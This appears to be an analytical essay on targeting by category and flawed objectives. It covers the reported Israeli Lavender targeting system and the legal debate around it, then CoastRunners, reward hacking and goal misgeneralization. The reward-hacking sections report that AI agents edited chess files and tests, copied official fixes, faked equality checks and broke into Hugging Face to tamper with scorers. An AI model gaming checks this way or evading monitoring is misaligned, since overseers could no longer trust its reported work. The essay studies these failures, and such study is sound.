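In an armed conflict, attackers may target members of the opposing forces, including the fighters of an organised armed group. They may target civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, Heller (2013) concluded that some of the American patterns clearly showed that a person belonged to one of these categories and that others never could. The rest might suffice, but only with evidence about the target that the United States was unlikely to have before the attack.

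Three invented examples show the difference:

| What the operators see | Is it enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Men firing rockets at troops | Yes | Firing them is direct participation in hostilities |
| Armed men driving towards a battle | Perhaps | They may be fighters, guards or villagers, and on either side |
| Men of military age in a district where militants operate | No | The pattern fits most of the district's male residents |

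Better intelligence could settle the case of the armed men, but it would not fix the pattern in the last row. An operator could verify every man's age and location and still not know whether he was a fighter.

Heller also tested signature strikes against human rights law, which forbids arbitrary killing. He found that most of the strikes that the law of war permits would fail this stricter test, so a strike's legality often depends on which body of law governs it.

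### How Lavender reportedly rated a population

People watched the drone's targets before and during each signature strike. In Gaza, software reportedly took over much of the work of deciding who fitted the pattern. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published jointly with the Israeli outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. By their account, the process ran as follows:

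1. Staff gave the software data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software learned which features these people had in common.
3. It searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100.
4. The army set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
5. An officer made a brief check. Other programs tracked the person and alerted the army when he came home, and the air force bombed the house.

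The officers did not list the features. But the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had written a book recommending a machine of this kind, without naming Lavender. His examples of features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

All of these are proxy features, and some would have lost much of their predictive value once the bombing began. One officer said that people in Gaza change phones all the time in war, and families who flee also change address. If Lavender used such features and had learned them from peacetime data, the war would have caused a distribution shift, because ordinary residents would have started to behave more like the militants in its training examples.

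### Moving the threshold and changing the examples

The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the number changed constantly because it depended on "where you set the bar". On days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. The software then began to propose police officers and civil defence workers.

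An invented calculation shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose that 40,000 of 2.3 million residents are fighters.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Other people marked | Total marked | Share who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50%, or 20,000 | 0.05%, or about 1,100 | 21,100 | 5% |
| Middle | 83%, or 33,200 | 0.16%, or about 3,600 | 36,800 | 10% |
| Low | 95%, or 38,000 | 1%, or 22,600 | 60,600 | 37% |

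The middle row roughly matches the reported totals. Going from that row to the low threshold adds 4,800 fighters and 19,000 other people. The cause is the same as with the lorries in the busy district.

The training examples determine whom a person has to resemble to get a high score. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained on those examples may rate a rescue worker highly because he communicates like other rescue workers. Raising the threshold is a poor remedy, since the most typical rescue workers could still score above it.

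The army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90% correct. At the peak, when 37,000 people were marked, a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 were marked wrongly. But the sample is weak evidence of the error rate on days when the threshold for marking someone was lower.

The meaning of "correct" is also unclear. In one passage, +972 says the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, and in another it says the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the staff counted affiliation alone as correct, more than 10% of the marked people may have been civilians.

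### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to the voice. The army assumed that any woman marked as a target was a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with nearly 18 years at an hour per name.

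Checking for a male voice on the line could catch a woman marked in error, but not the wrong man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a Hamas operative gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. In those cases the software had assessed one person's records while the army tracked and bombed another, which is a failure of individuation.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had little time, but they believed a missile was about to hit them. Lavender's targets were mostly at home with their families. The officers said they were under pressure from superiors, who shouted at them for more targets. One said that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

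The sources also said that the army set an advance limit on how many civilians an attack on a junior militant could kill, and that in the first weeks the limit was up to 15 or 20. If so, the army also judged proportionality for a whole class of people, without weighing each man's military importance against the risk to the family in the house.

Some officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another said that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Grief surely distorts judgement, but in earlier wars the army had investigated each such target and chosen only senior ones. Without a fast list, it would probably have carried out fewer strikes on homes, rather than the same number ordered by grieving soldiers.

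The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, but the army reportedly approved the lists at about that time or later.

### The Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on people connected with armed groups, and calls the claim that it selects targets autonomously "completely false". According to the IDF's account, last updated in October 2026, an entry in the database cannot be the only basis for treating somebody as a target. A trained analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorised officer must approve the result, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF also says that its procedures require an assessment of civilian harm for each strike and do not permit strikes on a category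 of people without such assessments.

The IDF went further in a statement to the Guardian, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, for which +972 obtained a recording and slides. He described a system that learns from known militants, rates other people by their similarity to them and had helped find Hamas commanders in 2021. He may have meant a system other than Lavender, but the IDF's broad denial would still be wrong. He did agree with the IDF that people make the final decisions.

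The IDF mostly describes its rules and the officers mostly describe what happened, so both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules. But the officers also said that their superiors had lifted any requirement to look at the underlying intelligence, which the IDF denies. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that senior Israeli officers disagreed over whether the technology's recommendations received enough scrutiny. That suggests a real problem but does not confirm the 20-second figure.

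### A list of names made from a class

The four questions from the first section show where the two accounts of Lavender diverge.

| Question | Lavender according to +972 Magazine | Lavender according to the IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description? | Staff who choose the training examples; the software learns the features | The military, following the legal definitions |
| Who tests whether a person fits it? | The software | An analyst, with help from a database |
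| Who picks among those who fit? | Staff who set the threshold and load names for tracking | Analysts and commanders |
| Who confirms the pick? | An officer, in about 20 seconds | An intelligence officer, then a commander |

On either account, Lavender is a decision-support system, and a person approves each strike. If the officers are right, software produced the names by applying a class description, and some of the names were wrong. Each attack still looks like one on a particular target, because the bomb goes to a named man's house. But if the person approves a name without checking why the software produced it, the class description still largely determines who is attacked.

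*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates decision-support systems that process intelligence from those that nominate targets. The IDF puts Lavender in the first group, while +972's sources put it in the second. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reported Israeli use to argue that such systems increasingly shape the identification, selection and nomination of targets. They say this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Bias, system errors and speed can weaken oversight even when a person remains formally in charge.

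They want regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, and the Geneva text shows why. A bomb aimed at a house that an officer has approved does not meet its description of an autonomous weapon, because a person has determined a specific target. The text does not require the officer to have spent any particular time on the approval or to have seen any evidence.

### Could the same tools improve verification?

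Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy, thinks systems like Lavender can help militaries verify targets. His article for the Lieber Institute, *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), also discusses Gospel, a related Israeli system that suggests buildings rather than people. Intelligence that analysts overlook or send to the wrong place can lead to attacks on the wrong target. Software can gather everything known about a person, update it faster than people could, and leave analysts more time to assess it. Because militaries have a duty to verify targets, Schmitt considers it at least arguable that failing to use such tools would sometimes be unlawful.

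He finds nothing inherently unlawful in either system. He thinks the complaint about 20 seconds is taken out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one of several steps, and some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take little time to verify. He adds that verifying a person who might be taking part in hostilities but is not currently fighting takes far more effort, and most of the men whom Lavender reportedly marked were at home.

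Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems, and his description of Lavender as a database with no predictive function largely follows the IDF's. If +972's sources are right, the later steps he relies on assessed civilian harm but not whether the man was a fighter. Schmitt calls reports of officers accepting outputs without further assessment "especially troubling". He also expects many soldiers to trust their own instincts over a machine, which can endanger civilians too.

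*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says that a model that estimates the probability that someone is a militant could make targeting more transparent and accurate. But analysts and commanders must understand how the model reached its answer, and should corroborate it with other intelligence, such as a human source. The corroboration also has to be independent of the data the software used, and the Patriot crew's check may not have been.

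Human Rights Watch (2026) doubts that armed forces will keep to such conditions. It warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes, and of a gradual weakening of civilian protection as states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. According to the officers, the time that software saved in Gaza went into attacking more targets rather than checking each one.

### Killing by category

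Better data would not answer every objection to choosing people by profile. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a study for the Geneva Academy, explains that the law of war allows "categorical" killing. A soldier may attack an enemy soldier for belonging to the enemy's forces, even one who threatens nobody at the time. Police officers, who act under human rights law, may use lethal force only against someone who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and they must judge the threat in the circumstances of the moment.

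Brehm calls this the duty to individuate the use of force. It requires the officer to confirm that a person is the one somebody assessed, and also to judge whether force against that person is necessary now. She concludes that outside combat, people must be personally engaged in every use of force. In combat she would require active human control over every attack, with continuous or at least frequent checks.

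Two rulings of the European Court of Human Rights support her reading. East Germany had lined its border with mines and automatic guns and ordered its guards to "annihilate" anyone who crossed illegally. The court condemned both the devices and the orders' categorical nature. In a Turkish case, a boy named Erkan Erol followed his sheep into a fenced minefield around a military post and lost a leg. The court accepted that the mines were there to protect soldiers but found the fence and warning signs clearly insufficient. Brehm infers that a state using such a broad target profile must effectively keep out people who fit the profile but whom it may not kill.

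Robotic sentry guns raise the same problem. Supporters of using them in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas argue that anything there with a human shape and body heat must be an enemy, because civilians cannot get in. Brehm notes that North Korean defectors and at least one South Korean civilian have crossed the zone. A profile based only on shape and body heat would match all of them, as well as a soldier trying to surrender.

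A more detailed profile would select fewer people, but it still would not show whether they were valid targets. In *Targeting people* (2019), a paper for Article 36, Brehm argues that detecting a firearm would not make its holder a valid target, even together with data on clothing, gestures and location, because legal categories such as direct participation in hostilities depend on context. Some profiles also use features that people cannot easily change, such as being male, and so give civilian men less protection than other civilians. Both the American method of counting the dead and the reported check on Lavender's targets relied on whether a person was male. Brehm adds that a commander who finds a person matching a lawful description may still decide not to attack.

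Brehm was writing about weapons that apply force without anyone first evaluating the sensor data, so her argument applies to Lavender only to the extent that officers approved targets without evaluating them. Others judge such systems by whether they wrongly kill fewer people in total than human decision-makers would. Someone who takes that view might accept a list with a 5% error rate if officers working alone had a rate of 15%. Brehm replies that people must also be able to explain why they attacked a particular person, which a low overall error rate does not enable them to do. The comparison would also require reliable error rates for both methods, and the IDF's account gives none.

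Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a statement issued before the Geneva conference of November 2026, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until rules are in place. Its authors, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot, want those rules to do three things:

- prevent such systems from serving as the primary basis for decisions about life and death
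- let people refuse to have their personal data flow into them
- make states disclose which targeting functions they use and any harm that results.

They answer the argument about better verification by pointing to practice, which they say has so far meant more attacks with scant human evaluation.

The Gaza reports support that answer, but they don't show that a military with stricter procedures would do the same. The proposed rule on the "primary basis" may also change less than it appears to. The IDF already says that Lavender is never the sole basis for a target, and an army could similarly say that such a system is never the primary basis. Outsiders could not check either claim without records of what each analyst looked at, so the proposal's demand for traceability may be its most useful part.

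### The strikes on Iran in 2026

American officials have acknowledged using AI in the war with Iran, but have released little about particular targets. On 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that advanced AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes his statement and reports that in earlier demonstrations with the Maven Smart System, a US military platform, 20 people did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003.

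According to Georgia Tech (2026), Maven's algorithms find potential targets in satellite images and other intelligence, and Anthropic's language model Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. This explains what the software is for, but it is not evidence of how anyone chose a given target in Iran. Cooper's "seconds" refer to preparatory work, and he did not say how long people took to approve a strike.

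*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that US forces killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, when they bombed a school in Minab on 28 February. Four and a half months later, the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the bombing. The paper refers to reporting about artificial intelligence in connection with the attack, but any claim that software nominated the school remains an allegation. A person may have made the mistake, or the person and the software may both have relied on the same faulty intelligence.

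That same February, Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, see the dispute as one over who sets the limits on machines in war. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects that this limit seems to treat the mere presence of a person who authorises the strike as the central safeguard. Whether such a person was a safeguard in Iran depends on what reviewers could see, how long they spent on each target and how many nominations they rejected.

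## The boat-racing agent that never finished the race: reward functions as descriptions of outcomes

A reward function gives ratings, as Lavender reportedly did, but it rates behaviour rather than people and usually has no threshold. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number from the reward function after each step, and adjusts itself so that whatever led to a high total becomes more likely. If a run has T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, its total is

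G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training searches for behaviour that makes G as large as possible on average.

A reward function gives every possible run a total reward, including runs its designer never imagined, so the designer describes a class without knowing its members. A mine explodes under the first thing that meets its trigger conditions, whereas training compares many runs and keeps moving towards those with the highest totals, without anyone having to approve the resulting behaviour.

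Having the agent copy one run by an expert round the course is closer to naming an instance. The agent still needs some rule for what counts as copying, because the other boats will be in different places next time, but it has little reason to try anything the expert didn't do. But somebody must be able to do the task first, and the agent will probably not do it much better than they did. Researchers use reward functions largely because they want agents to find solutions that nobody can demonstrate.

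### CoastRunners

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes a well-known case of a reward function going wrong. OpenAI was training agents on computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used the game to measure how well their agents could race.

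The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. On average it scored 20% higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

The game's makers, not OpenAI, wrote the description that the agent followed. They presumably wrote it for players who already wanted to win the race and saw the targets as an extra. The points worked well enough for those players, but they were a poor guide for an agent that had no other information about the goal.

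A designer could instead give 1 point for finishing and 0 for anything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that designers often avoid this because an agent can learn little from such rare rewards. An agent that steers at random may never finish, so it scores 0 whatever it does. Experts therefore use a reward that arrives more often, which they typically find by trial and error. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the CoastRunners targets as a reward of this kind, which was meant to help the agent along the way but changed which behaviour was best.

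Such a reward is safe if it is "potential-based". In the simplest case, the reward for each step is the change in some quantity, such as the boat's distance along the course. A boat that gains ten points by moving forward loses them by moving back, so a full circle earns nothing. But the targets in the lagoon reappeared, so the boat earned points again on each circle.

Clark and Amodei also suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone would try to finish the race. They thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is right throughout training, as the next section describes.

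### The best of ten and the best of ten thousand

An invented version of the race shows why errors in the description matter more when an agent searches for high scores. Suppose an agent plays at random and keeps its highest-scoring run. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the boat stays on the course and scores the percentage of the course it covers, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. In the other run, it drifts into a lagoon and circles there, scoring 120 without covering any of the course.

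The score and the real aim match in 99.9% of runs. A researcher who watched 100 runs would have a 90% chance of seeing no circling.

| Runs to pick from | Chance that the winner is circling | Winner's average score | Winner's average progress round the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 91 | 90% |
| 100 | 10% | 101 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 113 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 120 | Almost 0% |

With n runs, the chance that at least one is circling is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and a single circling run beats all the others because no other run can score above 100. Going from 10 runs to 100 raises the average score by ten points without getting the boat any further. At 10,000 runs, the score is the highest in the table, but the boat almost never races.

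A weapon that wrongly accepts one lorry in a hundred as a target makes mistakes in proportion to the number of lorries it meets. In this example, only one run in a thousand is a circling run, but that rarity gives little protection when the agent searches many runs, because it keeps whichever scores highest.

More searching does not always do harm. If circling scored 95 instead of 120, the best of 10,000 runs would almost certainly be one that raced properly and covered more than 99% of the course. An error in a reward function therefore does the most damage when it affects the highest scores, which designers may not see until a strong search reaches them.

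Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The example shows one way this happens. The score was accurate for nearly all runs, but selecting for a high score led to the few where it was wrong. The example also shows that the law is a matter of degree, since the same score was a good target for an agent that picked from ten runs.

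### Agents that can read the scoring code

An agent that plays at random can find the lagoon only by chance. A language model can reason about how somebody will score its work, and it can often read the scoring program. This makes a flaw much easier to find than it would be with one chance in a thousand.

Researchers call the result specification gaming, meaning that an agent satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its author did not want. "Reward hacking" originally meant exploiting a reward during training, but many people now use it for any such cheating. In most of the tests below, the models received no reward for their scores, so their behaviour is evidence of what earlier training had taught them.

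In early 2025 the research group Palisade told seven models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any of them, and ran hundreds of trials with each. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces. The other five models did not try to hack the game without hints from the researchers. One of them was o1, a more powerful successor to o1-preview, so capability alone does not explain the behaviour.

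The models could not beat Stockfish honestly, which may have led them to cheat. But models also cheat on tasks that people can do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring system had already stored, returned it, and disabled part of the timing check.

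METR found such hacks in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, including one where o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the research tasks made hacking easier and more salient by showing the model the whole scoring function. The research tasks may also just have been harder.

Finding a hack usually means reading the agent's work and judging what it was trying to do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by changing the automatic tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. Agents are told to follow the instructions, so any agent that passes the tests has disobeyed.

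OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks made impossible by changing one value in the tests for real software projects, and 2.9% of short, self-contained problems changed in the same way. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

### How often it happened in 2026

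By 2026, published rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% to more than half, mainly because some tasks gave more opportunity to cheat than others. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 17 models attempted 38 tasks once each, with no encouragement to cheat, and produced 105 hacks in 646 attempts (16%). The rate was 30.5% on tasks modelled on a research pipeline and 2.9% on the rest. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted a shortcut in every task and found hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models.

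*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such research, warns against pooling these rates. Each one describes certain models with certain tools on certain tasks.

Models also cheat in different ways. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 averaged 1.6 and 0.8 hacks per run. They mostly looked up which test questions they had failed and wrote training examples for those questions. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. In three of their four hacks, they repeated the same training recipe with different random starting points and kept the best score. Like the boat circling the lagoon, they found a way to score higher without doing the task better, in this case through luck.

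There is good evidence that training on scores increases the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and it gamed its instructions 32% to 170% more often than the first. The increase was much larger in programming tasks, but it also appeared in other tasks. In one test, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often when the customer was angry.

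The increase may be partly due to greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, but the agent needs little skill to leave out a link.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined recordings of agents that had passed a test. It counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately exploited the test in a way that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, which asks agents to repair real software, many agents had found the official fix in the project's stored history and copied it.

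| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The two newest models reversed the trend. Luo and colleagues do not attribute this to better alignment, because they had not checked that every model had the same access to the project history and the internet. Comparing only the tasks a model passed also makes a model look better if it stops cheating and fails instead, but this accounts for only about seven points of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

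Writing about GPT-5.6 Sol before the newer models came out, METR (2026) also warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. This seems less likely for the copied repairs, because an agent has to open the project history to copy from it, and the recording would normally show this. A subtler cheat could be mistaken for honest work, since the judges treated a pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

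Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. In an earlier study, 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

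The most serious case so far occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt and METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In their reasoning, the agents most often explained the attack as a way to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

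### The designer's error or the model's misconduct?

"Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild," OpenAI's 2016 article, attributes the failure to the reward function, and for CoastRunners that is hard to dispute. The agent had no concept of a race and, as METR points out, could not have known that it was doing anything its designers didn't want.

Modern language models can often tell when their work departs from what the user intended. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. The agents in BAITBENCH frequently submitted work that they had recognised as invalid. METR concluded that such models seem to be misaligned with their users' goals, since they understand those goals well enough.

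This may not apply to every hack. On some of METR's tasks, o3 reliably thought that it had done what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that a model may treat a test as a puzzle in which unusual solutions are welcome. Thaman found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of hacks, and suggests that they often frame the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The instructions can also be at fault. Luo and colleagues did not count it as hacking when an agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the marking scheme required an existing one.

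Much of the disagreement comes from treating the training reward and the task description as the same thing. In 2016, OpenAI used the same reward to train the agent and to judge it. With a language model, the developer chooses the training rewards, and somebody else may write the task months later. METR had tried its tasks on people, paying them more for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did, though a few had used simpler methods, such as starting the clock late. The task descriptions were therefore clear enough for people. The error was more likely in the developer's training rewards, which had reinforced high scores however the model got them. One can call what o3 did misconduct and still hold the developer responsible for training the model to do it.

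An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports this. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researchers gave o3 information that its users wanted one thing and its grader would reward another. The model favoured the grader, and did so more strongly as training went on.

In the terms of the first section, the boat-racing agent had only the description (D) and the test (T), with no way to work out the intention (I), so the description needed to specify that the aim was to finish the race. A model like o3 can often infer the intention from a short brief, but it may still act on the test because training rewarded doing so. Once a model can say that the brief's author would object, a more detailed brief may not help much, because it adds only what the model could already infer.

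A flaw in one reward function may also affect how a model behaves on tasks that have no score. Rogero summarises a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that had learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this behaviour in casual conversations but not in more complex tasks.

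### What reduced it

Researchers have tried changing the instructions, giving agents a way out, and closing the loopholes. The results vary a great deal:

| Change | Test | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and report faulty tests | *ImpossibleBench*, short problems, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Similar wording | *ImpossibleBench*, real software, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Let the agent hand the task to a person | *ImpossibleBench*, real software, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
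| The same option | *ImpossibleBench*, real software, o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Ask the agent not to cheat | METR, one research task, o3 | 80% | 80% |
| Ask for methods the designer likely intended | METR, the same task, o3 | 80% | 95% |
| Close the shortcuts | Thaman | About 6.5% | About 0.8% |

METR ran each version of its prompt only 20 times, so the rise from 80% to 95% is three extra runs and could be chance. The lack of any clear improvement is more informative than that rise. In BAITBENCH, too, prompts about valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

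Instructions seem to have worked best when they gave the agent an alternative to cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* there was no honest way to pass, so an agent that stopped lost nothing it could have earned legitimately. In METR's task an honest solution existed but would have scored worse than cheating, and telling the agent "please do not cheat" didn't change that. This explanation is only plausible, because the tests also differed in other ways.

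A way out made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1 than to GPT-5. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the option of skipping an impossible task strongly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but barely changed or slightly increased gaming by the others. Forbidding the exact exploit by name reduced gaming in nearly all the models they tested, but they point out that the author of a real task would seldom know which exploit to name.

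Changing what the agent can access is often more reliable. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also performed worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though agents could still write code that recognised a particular test.

Developers can also use another model to detect hacking during training and punish it. METR warns that this rewards a model for hacks the monitor misses, and would prefer that developers use the monitor to find and fix flaws in the scoring. Rogero describes another method, inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so it does not learn to defy them. Anthropic had some success with this method, but nobody fully understands why it works, and later research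 has found gaps.

Repairing a test can be harder than it looks. Luo and colleagues blocked access to a project's history in one task and confirmed that the old exploit no longer worked, but a readable copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. In another task, three models had downloaded a description of an industrial robot that they were supposed to reconstruct from its parts. With the internet blocked, one of their nine new attempts succeeded honestly.

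## The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin: a class learned from examples

The boat in CoastRunners followed a reward that did not match what OpenAI wanted. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that is right in every training game, because the agent is rewarded only in those games and has to generalise from them to games it has never played.

Learning a class from examples is the reverse of writing a description. A manager who has no time to define "outdated" might delete four old reports by hand and tell an agent to get rid of the others like them. The agent then infers the class from those instances. Much of machine learning works this way. The trainer picks the examples, but nobody writes the description, and often nobody knows what it is. Training settles on one of the many descriptions that fit the examples, and it may become clear which one only when the agent encounters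 something that fits some of those descriptions but not others.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the aim. But in every one of these levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

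The agent became good at reaching the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and published exact rates in *CoinRun*. On 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place, their agent got it 59.13% of the time. This is weak evidence that the agent was seeking the coin, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

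"Go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues tested which one the agent had learned by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. But a different part of the same program, which estimates how good each position is and guides the training, had learned a different substitute for the coin and gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

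Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result, and more such levels helped further. A tiny difference in reward was enough to produce the improvement at 2%. If an agent that ignores the coin still picks up 59% of the moved ones by accident, it loses only about 0.8% of the total reward (2% × 41%).

This remedy is easy, but a trainer would think of moving the coin only after suspecting that its position might matter. The position also has to vary widely enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, agents kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

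### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as behaviour in a new situation that fits some goal other than the intended one, even though the system is capable of achieving the intended goal. "Capable" here means that a little further training or a better prompt would be enough. The definition doesn't require the system to have a goal represented inside it, or to want anything.

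One of their examples shows why the skill matters. An agent in a simulated landscape earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. The order changed from game to game, but the agent had a partner that knew it, and learned to follow that partner. The researchers then tried two changes:

- They turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.
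- They swapped the partner for one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it capably round the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe the penalties.

Only the second change caused goal misgeneralization, and it also did more damage. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, but the agent that followed the wrong partner scored far below zero.

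Researchers can tell whether an agent has lost the intended goal or the skill to pursue it by scoring the agent on the suspected proxy as well as the true goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this for levels where the two goals require different behavior. The results suggest that the agents were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy in those levels.

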